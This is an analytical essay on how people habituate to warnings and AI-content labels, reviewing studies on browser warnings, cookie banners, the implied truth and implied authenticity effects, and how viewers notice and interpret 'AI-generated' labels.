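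Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people kept obeying the warnings, since a fall in brain activity would not matter much if they did. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. At first they rejected 87 percent of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 percent.

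This decline occurred even though the students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. Some of it may have been reasonable learning, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app. But both groups had the same opportunity to learn that, so the 21-point gap between them probably reflects a difference in attention.

Habituation also spreads to notices people have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues describe an experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a box that reported their score. A single security warning replaced the box after either the first or the fifteenth picture. People who had already dismissed 14 boxes paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, and the effect's size depended on how closely the warning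 resembled the box. Some participants saw a yellow duck instead of a warning, which let the researchers rule out general tiredness as the cause.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two more field experiments and a brain-imaging study. They showed that making warnings look different from ordinary notifications, or having people respond to them differently, can reduce this carry-over.

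Ben-Shahar and Schneider's accumulation problem is therefore worse than a shortage of time. A legislature can't assume that people will pay attention to a required label just because it is new. If it looks like the small gray tags that platforms already attach to posts, viewers may have already learned to ignore labels like it.

### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings are the best counterexample. In 2013 many security experts thought warning users was futile. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief in *Alice in Warningland*, using 25.4 million warnings shown during normal browsing in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite each type of warning.

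| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a scam (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed at least three quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had produced much more pessimistic results, but most of them tested older warning designs, and in one study over 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past the warning.

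Much of the difference between these warnings and a privacy policy is probably that the warnings interrupt the user. A browser warning fills the page, and the user can't continue without dealing with it. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent simulated scam emails to 60 people. The scam fooled 90 percent of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45 percent of those who saw an interrupting warning in the same browser, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

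The warnings also have a safe default, since a user who does nothing or closes the window stays off the dangerous site. But the quickest way to dismiss a cookie banner with pre-ticked boxes is to accept everything.

Users also seem to heed warnings more when they are rare, though the effect of rarity is harder to separate from that of accuracy. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, whereas many SSL warnings result from harmless mistakes in how a site is set up. SSL warnings were also the most common type in Chrome, with 16.7 million recorded, compared with 6 million for malware and fewer than 400,000 for phishing. Among SSL warnings, users overrode 82 percent of those about the most frequent error but only 57 percent of those about expired certificates, which were about a third as common. Chrome users may have become more fatigued than Firefox users because Firefox could save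 a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit.

Akhawe and Felt did not isolate the cause of the gap between the browsers. Chrome completely blocked access to some important sites, such as PayPal, when it couldn't verify them. This removed cases where users would have been especially likely to heed a warning, and could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference. The case for rarity therefore rests more on the experiments by Vance and colleagues than on the browser data.

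These warnings also don't depend on the site's operator being honest, because the browser checks each site against Google's list of suspicious sites. An AI label lacks this advantage if it relies on a video's creator to declare that AI was used. A platform also can't interrupt people for every AI-edited picture, because the interruptions would soon be as routine as cookie banners.

### Europe's attempt to reduce the banners

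To make cookie banners rarer, the European Commission proposed Article 88b in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The provision would have let people express their choice about cookies through an automatic signal instead of answering each website separately. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that it could rid the European internet of cookie banners, but that governments in the Council of the EU wanted to delete the provision after intensive lobbying. The Council removed it on June 18, 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026). In September, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to restore it.

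The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 without the provision. Its text would make a website wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). It would also drop the consent requirement for some low-risk cookies, such as those that measure advertising based on a page's content. None of this is law yet. KIberblick (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate.

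The exemptions would remove some banners. The four-month wait would help less, because it applies to each website separately and does not prevent the first request. Someone who visited as many sites as McDonald and Cranor estimated could still face more than a thousand first requests a year. A browser signal would deal with those too, but only if websites had to obey it. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, was voluntary and failed because websites did not obey it.

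### Fatigue with AI labels

Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that as laws and platforms make AI labels more common, people will start to ignore them the way they ignore cookie banners. The prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mainly the analogy with cookie banners. No published experiment appears to have shown people AI labels over weeks or months and measured whether their response declined.

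Existing experiments typically show people a label once. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), for example, participants saw AI-generated material about universal basic income only once. The label made the material seem less accurate but had little effect on their support for the policy. The paper lists the single exposure as a limitation and notes that repeated labeling might work differently.

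*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tracked people's unaided judgment over a series of items. Participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71 percent over the first ten items to 61 percent over items 21 to 30, while accuracy at recognizing AI-generated text stayed at about 56 percent. The analysis was exploratory and did not account for people dropping out. If the decline is real, people might need more help from labels late in a long session, but the study does not show whether they would still notice them.

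AI labels lack most of what made browser warnings effective. They usually don't interrupt anyone, they may appear on a large share of posts, and much of what they mark is harmless. If the theory of habituation is right, people should soon stop noticing them. But a label that viewers normally overlook may still help someone who becomes suspicious of a particular video and looks for one. An eye-tracking study would not measure that benefit.

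Irfan wants regulators to standardize how labels appear and behave so that people learn what they mean, but Vance and colleagues found that people stop noticing a warning sooner if it always looks the same. One compromise would be to keep the wording fixed and vary the color or animation, but nobody seems to have tried this with AI labels.

A good test would have to separate habituation from changes in how people feel about AI. If labels had less effect in 2028 than in 2026, people might have stopped noticing them, or they might simply have stopped minding AI-generated content. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to do this, developed for software that advises human decision-makers. It splits the effect at time *t* into two parts:

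τ_t = δ_t + Δ_t

Here τ_t is the effect on people who have had the tool all along, δ_t is the effect on people who first encounter it at *t*, and Δ_t is the part due to habituation.

To test whether people become habituated to AI labels, researchers could randomly divide several thousand users of a social media feed into three groups for twelve weeks. One group would see no labels, one would see them only in the final week, and one would see them throughout. In the final week, all three groups would see the same deceptive synthetic videos and say whether they believed them. If labels reduced belief by 10 percentage points in the group that had just started seeing them and by 4 points in the group that had seen them throughout, habituation would have weakened the effect by 6 points. Changing attitudes to AI could not explain the difference, because all three groups would have been studied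 over the same period. The same design could test the repeated reminders that some laws require chatbots to give.

A fourth group could see labels only on realistic videos of events that never happened, rather than on every retouched photograph. If its members still responded strongly to them in the twelfth week, lawmakers would have good reason to require labels on much less content.

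## Labels on some posts but not others

Labeling less content might slow label fatigue, but it would also leave more posts without a label. If some false posts carry a warning, a reader may assume that the unlabeled posts have passed a check and believe them more, which is called the implied truth effect. This is the opposite of what the unraveling argument assumes, which is that buyers treat silence as bad news.

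### Fact-check tags on false headlines

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began adding the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that fact-checkers had found to be false. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how these tags affected belief in stories that had no tag. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 invented headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw no tags, and the rest saw the tag on six of the invented headlines.

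Without any tags, participants gave the false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. When some headlines were tagged, those averaged 0.187 and the untagged false ones 0.229. After statistical adjustment, a tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.0324, while tags on other headlines raised an untagged headline's rating by 0.0112, about a third as much. Both effects are small, possibly because many people missed the tag or did not understand it.

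Pennycook and colleagues therefore used a much more obvious warning in their next experiment, a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture. They asked 1,568 people who sometimes share political content whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, 16 true and 16 false. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing a headline.

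| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were in use, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. A headline that had passed a check would now be stamped "TRUE", so participants had no reason to trust an unstamped one more. Their answers to a later question support this explanation. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0 percent when both stamps were used.

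It is reasonable to draw this conclusion from a missing warning. Pennycook and colleagues use a Bayesian model, in which readers update their beliefs according to the rules of probability, to show that a missing warning should make a headline more believable, whatever the reader thought of it beforehand. In the sharing experiment, stamping twelve false headlines left twenty unstamped, of which sixteen were true. A reader who started out thinking that half of the headlines were true would have been right to raise that to 80 percent for the unstamped ones, but the four false headlines among them benefited too.

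The experiment probably encouraged this reasoning more than Facebook does, because participants learned at the start that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines. They also only said what they would share, rather than actually sharing it.

### AI labels on images

A fact-check tag marks a story as disputed, but an AI label usually indicates only how an image was made. Viewers would therefore naturally conclude that an image without an AI label is a real photograph. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether AI labels would have an "implied un-manipulated effect." Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect.

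Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the implied authenticity effect among 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts. Six showed news photographs of real events, and six showed AI-generated or AI-altered images that had already circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

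One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. One group saw a process-based label, which describes how content was made ("AI-generated"), and the other saw a harm-based label, which warns that content may mislead ("Misleading"). On a scale from 0 to 1, "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of an image by 0.091 and "Misleading" by 0.093, both a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by 0.019, or about 0.06 standard deviations. This spillover was about a fifth the size of the direct effect, compared with a third for the fact-check tags.

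The spillover is not necessarily harmful, because half of the pictures were real. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of picture separately, belief rose by 0.024 for authentic photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, which could easily be due to chance. More belief in real photographs is a benefit. Participants gave them an average of only about 0.63, so they doubted much that had really happened, and labels on the fakes may have slightly reduced that doubt. More belief in unlabeled fakes would be harmful, but this experiment does not establish that it occurred.

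The study does not rule this out either. The difference between 0.024 and 0.011 was not significant, and the estimate for fakes rests on only six images. Pawelczyk and colleagues say they have only weak evidence that the effect comes mainly from real photographs, and that their study was too small to settle the matter. Their participants were 31 years old on average and unusually skilled at using the internet. Only four were 65 or older, so the study provides little evidence about older people, who may be easier to mislead.

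*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger study, found a spillover in the same direction. Across its two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabeled content was more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe or share the labeled posts, even when the claims in them were true. The large sample makes the German result harder to dismiss as a fluke.

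The main evidence on the other side comes from Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*. They tested whether seeing labeled synthetic images made people more likely to think that later, unlabeled synthetic images were made by humans. The total effect was close to zero. They attribute this to two influences that cancelled out: the missing label made an image seem more authentic, but having seen labeled fakes made people more suspicious in general. If they are right, the balance could shift, for instance if suspicion faded as AI images became ordinary while people went on trusting images without a label.

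An implied authenticity effect therefore seems likely, but its size in practice is uncertain, and nobody has shown convincingly that it makes people believe more fakes.

### Real photographs with false captions

Plenty of visual misinformation involves no AI. Someone might post a real photograph of an old protest and say the protest happened yesterday. A platform that labeled AI images perfectly would still put no AI label on that post.

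Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included posts of this kind in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged whether the claims in news posts were true. True and false claims each appeared with both AI-generated and human-made images. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw posts with some labels missing or wrong.

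The labels helped a little with the problem they were meant to address, false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. But people who saw labels were worse than the control group at rejecting false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, the two groups that saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

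Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the labels as a shortcut, taking a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. This fits most of the results, but not all. If a missing label suggested truth, people should also have become more likely to believe true claims with human-made images, and they did not. Also, 67 percent of those who saw only correct labels said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have prompted that answer, but it is unexpected from people who trusted the labels to be complete.

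The researchers also suggest that labels may have led people to watch for AI and pay less attention to older kinds of deception. They note that Altay and Gilardi found no similar spillover from AI labels on headlines, so the problem may be specific to images.

This complicates the more reassuring interpretation of the German study. Extra trust in authentic photographs is good when the caption is true, but it also helps liars who put false captions on real photographs. If distraction is the cause, labeling every AI image might make the problem worse by adding more distractions.

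About 76 percent of participants who saw the labels nonetheless wanted them on real social media platforms. A legislature could therefore pass a popular labeling law that gives people more confidence in their judgment than the labels justify.

### How much labeling is enough

Partial labeling lowers belief in the false items that carry labels and may raise belief in those that do not. Whether it lowers belief on average depends on its coverage, meaning the share of false items that have a label. Let *c* be the coverage, *d* the amount by which a label lowers belief in an item, and *s* the amount by which seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabeled false item. Then:

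change in average belief = (1 − c)s − cd

This is negative, as lawmakers would want, only if *c* is greater than s/(s + d).

In the main German figures, *d* is 0.091 and *s* is 0.019. If a platform labels 10 percent of fakes, those labels lower average belief by 0.0091, but the spillover onto the other 90 percent raises it by 0.0171, for a net rise of 0.008. The two effects cancel out at about 17 percent coverage. At 50 percent, average belief falls by 0.036.

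| Figures used | Label lowers belief by (*d*) | Spillover (*s*) | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabeled images | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabeled AI images only | 0.091 | 0.011 (not significant) | 11% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy ratings | 0.0324 | 0.0112 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, sharing of false headlines | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |

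Pennycook and colleagues warn that tags would do more harm than good if fewer than one-third of false headlines received them, which is close to the figure from their sharing experiment. None of these thresholds is precise. The confidence interval for the German spillover runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which alone could put the break-even point anywhere between 6 and 25 percent. If the true effect on unlabeled fakes is zero, there is no threshold, and labeling any share of fakes helps.

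The possible harm below the threshold is also smaller than the possible benefit above it. With the main German figures, very low coverage could raise average belief in fakes by at most 0.019, while complete coverage would lower it by 0.091. A labeling law might therefore do slight harm if poorly enforced, but could do several times as much good if well enforced.

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that *s* stays the same at every level of coverage. Pennycook and colleagues labeled half or three quarters of the false headlines, and Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled half of the AI images. Neither team measured the spillover at 10 percent coverage, where it would matter most. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the spillover may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

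In a simple model, partial labeling backfires only when people overestimate its coverage. Suppose a viewer knows that half of the images in a feed are fake. The platform labels 10 percent of the fakes, and the viewer believes none of those. If the viewer knows the labeling rate, a missing label should raise the estimated chance that an image is real from 50 to about 53 percent, and average belief across all fakes would fall from 50 to 47 percent. But if the viewer thinks that the platform labels 75 percent of fakes, a missing label raises the estimate to 80 percent, and average belief in fakes rises to 72 percent.

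The formula also treats every false item as equally harmful. Deliberate deceivers are the least likely to label their fakes, and they benefit from the labels on other people's posts. If the most harmful fakes go unlabeled, a platform could be well above the break-even point and still leave the public worse off.

Coverage should be measured by how often people see a false item with its label, not by how many posts are labeled. According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. If a false story gets 80 percent of its views before its label appears, the label covers only 20 percent of them.

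Coverage will be even lower if the goal is to reduce belief in all misleading images. If AI produces 30 percent of them and a platform labels half of those, the platform has labeled 15 percent of all misleading images. That is slightly below the German break-even point, assuming the spillover is just as strong for real photographs with false captions.

Finally, the formula leaves out two effects of labels on belief in true content. Labels increase trust in honest photographs, which is a benefit, and reduce belief in true claims with AI illustrations, which is a harm. Real photographs may greatly outnumber fakes in a typical feed, so even a small gain in trust for each one could outweigh the harm from unlabeled fakes. Whether it does depends on how much worse it is to be fooled by a fake than to doubt a real photograph, and no survey experiment can settle that.

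### Marking what is genuine

The "TRUE" stamps suggest that platforms could prevent the implied truth effect by marking genuine content as well as fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a label such as "Human-made" alongside the AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a similar label that YouTube already uses, "Captured with a camera", which appears when a video's metadata confirms this.

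The sharing experiment shows a drawback of this approach. When "TRUE" stamps were in use, people's willingness to share true headlines that lacked one fell from about 41 to 35 percent. If the same happened with photographs, it would hurt people whose equipment or software did not record the proof that their pictures were real. A witness with an old phone, for example, might find it harder to be believed.

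A cheaper option is to tell people how incomplete the labeling is. The Bayesian model implies this should help, but a general explanation may not be enough. Pennycook and colleagues told participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps that unchecked headlines would have no stamp, and more than a third still thought the unstamped headlines had been verified. Telling people that the platform labels about one fake in ten might work better, since they would then have a reason to expect most fakes to be unlabeled. But the platform would need a reliable estimate of how many fakes it misses.

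Marks of authenticity also can't correct a false caption on a real photograph. If someone posts a photograph of an old protest and claims it happened yesterday, the label "Captured with a camera" would be accurate and might make the claim more convincing.

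## What people notice and understand in an "AI-generated" label

Labels can also mislead people about the posts that carry them. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began adding the label "Made with AI" to pictures. It relied partly on machine-readable marks, hidden data that image software writes into a file, for instance when someone uses an AI tool. Photographers soon found the label on ordinary photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024), many Photoshop tools triggered it even if AI had left 99 percent or more of the image untouched.

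In July Meta renamed the label "AI info." The old label had surprised many people who had made only minor edits, Meta explained in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, and the new one was meant to cover content either made or edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) noted that the change did not affect which pictures got a label. "AI info" is more accurate than "Made with AI" on a retouched photograph, but it gives the viewer less information, because it applies equally to a wedding picture with a widened background and an invented picture of a bombing. TikTok's creator label is similarly broad, covering content "completely generated or significantly edited by AI," according to the company's explanation quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

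Meta also suggested that it would consider the amount of AI editing. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, argues that this is also an inadequate test. Her example is a July 2024 deepfake that showed President Biden cursing about his opponents. It could have been just as misleading if AI had supplied only one word, the profanity.

### Whether people notice the label

A label's wording matters only if people notice it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment by König and colleagues in which 774 participants each read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. About half of the participants were also shown the note "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Only about 42 percent of that group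 later reported that the text had mentioned a source, and 85 percent of those correctly said it was ChatGPT or AI. Overall, about 36 percent of those shown the note correctly reported the source.

The note made no significant difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text. People may not mind nutrition advice from ChatGPT, or most of them may have missed the note. Participants also drafted a WhatsApp message summarizing the text for a friend, and only 17 of the 569 messages mentioned AI. Even if all 17 came from the half of participants whose text had the note, that is about 6 percent of that half, so almost none of the friends would have learned where the advice came from.

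People did even worse when the label was on a picture. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read a real news article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched image from the AI system DALL·E. They then asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
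|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with the agency's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labeled "AI-generated image" | 51.6% |

Nearly half of the people who saw a real photograph thought it was synthetic. And the 51.6 percent in the last row does not mean that half of the readers noticed the label, since 45.8 percent gave the same answer without one. Suppose that a share *n* of readers notice and remember a label, and that everyone else answers as if there were none. If *L* is the share who say "AI" with the label and *g* is the share who say so without it, then:

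n = (L − g)/(1 − g)

For the British image, this gives 0.058/0.542, or about 11 percent, with a range of about 1 to 20 percent from sampling error alone. The same correction lowers the share of German readers who noticed a source just slightly, from 42 to about 38 percent, because only 7 percent of readers there reported a source when the text had none.

The two studies asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but differences between the labels may explain part of the gap. The German note was a full sentence about the text people were reading, while the British label sat under the picture, where a photo credit normally goes, and many readers have probably learned to skip those. Readers in the British study spent over 90 seconds on the page on average, so inattention to the article itself doesn't explain the result.

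British readers who believed the picture was synthetic rated the outlet's quality lower and were less likely to request its newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Part of this link may exist because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect it of using AI. Adena and colleagues tried to rule this out by isolating the change in belief caused by the randomly assigned label. That change lowered ratings of the outlet, but the estimate of its effect on newsletter requests was too imprecise to interpret.

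In both experiments, people saw one article and had not had time to develop label fatigue. A social media feed is a harder setting for labels. YouTube shows the AI label on most videos only in the expanded description. It puts a more prominent label on the video itself only for sensitive topics such as health or elections.

A label that people notice may also distract them from the content. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people looking at portraits. When a portrait carried a label, people's eyes settled on more points but for less time at each, and they did not look at the portrait for longer overall. The label therefore seems to have divided their attention rather than increased it. This hardly matters for a portrait, but it might matter for a video whose details could reveal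 that it is fake. This was a small laboratory study, so it can't show how often people would look at the same label on a phone.

### What people think it means

People who do notice an "AI-generated" label tend to assume that AI did nearly all of the work. In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. An AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean false.

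Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out why. They told one group that a journalist had written the labeled articles and AI had only improved the style. They told another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. A fourth group saw the labels without any definition. The labels significantly lowered ratings only in the third and fourth groups, so people with no explanation reacted as if AI had produced the whole article without human supervision.

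Their direct answers were less extreme. On a seven-point scale, participants who had seen no definition agreed on average that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (5.11) but disagreed that it means AI chose the topic (3.29). They seem to picture AI doing all the writing, possibly on a human's instructions.

Giving participants a short definition removed the penalty for light AI use. However, they had to answer a question about the definition and then read it again before they saw any headlines, which no social media platform could expect of its users.

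People can also misjudge how much of a page a label covers. A few of the British readers took the label under the picture to mean that AI had written the article as well. In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a creator of finance posts described using AI to adapt magazine images to a layout without disclosing it, partly for fear that viewers would assume AI had generated the whole post and scroll past. The interviews included only two creators, but the fear is reasonable given Altay and Gilardi's results. If this fear is common, a label that people overinterpret will also discourage honest creators from using it.

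"AI-generated" did well in the main international study of label wording. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* summarizes the study, in which Epstein and colleagues surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each participant got one of nine terms and decided which of 20 descriptions of content it fit. People connected "AI generated," "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not it involved AI. "Synthetic" and "not real" did not clearly convey either idea. Some words also changed meaning in translation. Chinese speakers, for example, associated "artificial" with human involvement.

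Participants in that survey knew how the content had been made and had to decide whether the term fitted, whereas people on social media see the term and have to guess how the content was made. Someone can know that "AI-generated" covers a picture made with AI and still draw the wrong conclusion about a particular post.

In two experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one post each, all with misleading AI images, and asked those who saw a label how much it helped them judge whether the content was true. In the second experiment, "AI-generated" scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than a label warning that the image could mislead people. Participants apparently thought they learned more about truth from a label describing how the image was made than from one describing its potential harm. In the first experiment,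 however, the label "False" scored higher than "AI-generated," so the exact wording of the warning matters. Because every image in the study was misleading, people who treated "AI-generated" as a warning were right, but they would often be wrong in a feed full of harmless AI images.

Changing a label's appearance doesn't seem to solve this. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to a control group or one of ten label designs, which varied in tone, color and icons, position, and amount of detail. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report in their review of the study that all ten designs led people to believe the content was AI-generated or edited. People trusted some of the labels more than others.

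Participants in that study also asked for more information, such as which software the creator had used and which parts of the image had changed. LeeYouk cites research on news articles in which readers said they preferred detailed disclosures, but the detail made them less likely to trust the article or subscribe, as well as more likely to check sources. Lower trust is a bad result if the reporting is sound, but it helps readers if the reporting isn't.

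### Three questions that one label cannot answer

Readers use an "AI-generated" label to judge how an item was made, whether it shows a real event, and whether the claim attached to it is true. The label addresses only how the item was made, and often not very precisely.

For example, a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and uses AI to extend the sky so that the picture fits a magazine cover. A year later, someone else posts the picture and writes that the river burst its banks this morning. The platform detects the edit and adds the label "AI-generated."

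| Question | Correct answer | What a reader may conclude from the label |
|---|---|---|
| How was the picture made? | With a camera, then a small AI edit | Entirely by AI |
| Does it show a real event? | Yes | No |
| Is the caption true? | No | No |

The reader is right to doubt the caption's claim that the flood happened this morning, but doubts it only because they think the flood wasn't real. If the photographer then proves that it was, the reader has no reason left to doubt the date.

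Three separate statements would be clearer: "Edited with AI," "Photograph of a real flood," and "This flood happened last year." Software can often supply the first from marks in the file. The other two usually require a person to investigate and take a position on what is true. Leibowicz thinks this is why policymakers often prefer labels that describe the technique, which avoid giving a few social media companies more control over judgments about content. But many readers still judge the content from the label, even though nobody has checked whether the content is false.

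Altay and Gilardi recommend labeling false AI-generated content as false. That would be more useful to the reader than "AI-generated," but it covers only posts that a fact-checker has reviewed. A law requiring disclosure of AI use can't produce such a label, because the person disclosing may not know whether the claim is true, or may be lying about it.

### Testing labels before requiring them

One remedy is to make regulators or companies test whether people understand a label before they introduce it. In their comments on the first draft of the EU's code of practice for AI labels, Miotto and Helberger proposed testing whether users see the icons and accompanying messages, interpret them correctly and benefit from them. They also welcomed the draft's distinction between degrees of AI involvement. The second draft removed that distinction completely, according to the European Commission.

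The EU has since adopted testing in practice, though not as a general legal requirement. In the second draft, the drafters committed only to "preferably test" their icons before release. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that the Commission then tested its optional common icon with users and found that people recognized it better with a text label such as "modified." This is a good reason to add the text, but the icon could still confuse many people even with it.

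No AI labeling law appears to require that a label pass a comprehension test before it is used. EU medicines law provides a precedent by requiring the leaflet in a packet of pills to reflect consultations with patients on whether it is legible, clear and easy to use.

Paying participants to test labels would cost little. A survey of 385 people can estimate a percentage to within about 5 points. Testing one label against no label, with two groups of that size in each of the 24 official EU languages, would take roughly 18,500 people. Altay and Gilardi paid each participant £0.90 for about six minutes. At that rate, the test would cost around £17,000, before recruitment fees, translation and staff. Comparing ten designs would cost several times more, which is still little for a rule that covers hundreds of millions of people.

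Delay is probably the larger drawback. The Commission's web design guide warns that defining, testing and validating an icon can take a lot of time and effort, and the drafters of the code complained of a tight deadline. Results can also go out of date. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2023, when many Americans were unfamiliar with generative AI, and they expect that people may come to distinguish between labels more clearly. A regulator would have to repeat the tests every few years and be willing to change a label that people had recently learned.

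A badly designed test could also make a useless label look effective. If the British researchers had shown everyone the labeled AI image, they might have reported that most readers identified it correctly. They could tell how little the label had contributed only because another group saw the image without it. A good test would therefore show the label in a realistic feed, include a group that sees no label, and use separate questions for how the item was made, whether the event was real and whether the claim was true. A label would fail if it made people more likely to reject true claims, no matter how many of them could explain what "AI-generated" means.

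Some of this evidence may already exist inside companies. At a March 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, some industry participants said that most labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. Leibowicz, of Partnership on AI, writes that companies rarely publish detailed results about real users, and wants policies on AI labels to support sharing them. Requiring platforms to publish the results of tests they have already run would be quicker than commissioning new ones, but companies might then run fewer tests.

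## Labels on persuasive messages and deepfake videos

Many people miss or misunderstand AI labels, but better design could reduce both problems. Even a label that everyone sees and believes prevents harm only if it changes what they think or do. How much it should influence them depends on the content. A video of an official confessing to a crime is evidence only if it is genuine, so viewers who learn that it is fake should give it no weight. The strength of an argument for paying college athletes depends on the reasons it gives, so learning that AI wrote it should not change how readers judge it.

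### Persuasive messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on policy arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages about geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms, and corrected any factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rated it again. One group was told that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

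The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Support shifted 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, and 1.04 points less than with the human label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People's disbelief of the AI label can't explain these results, because 94.6 percent of those who saw it believed AI wrote the message.

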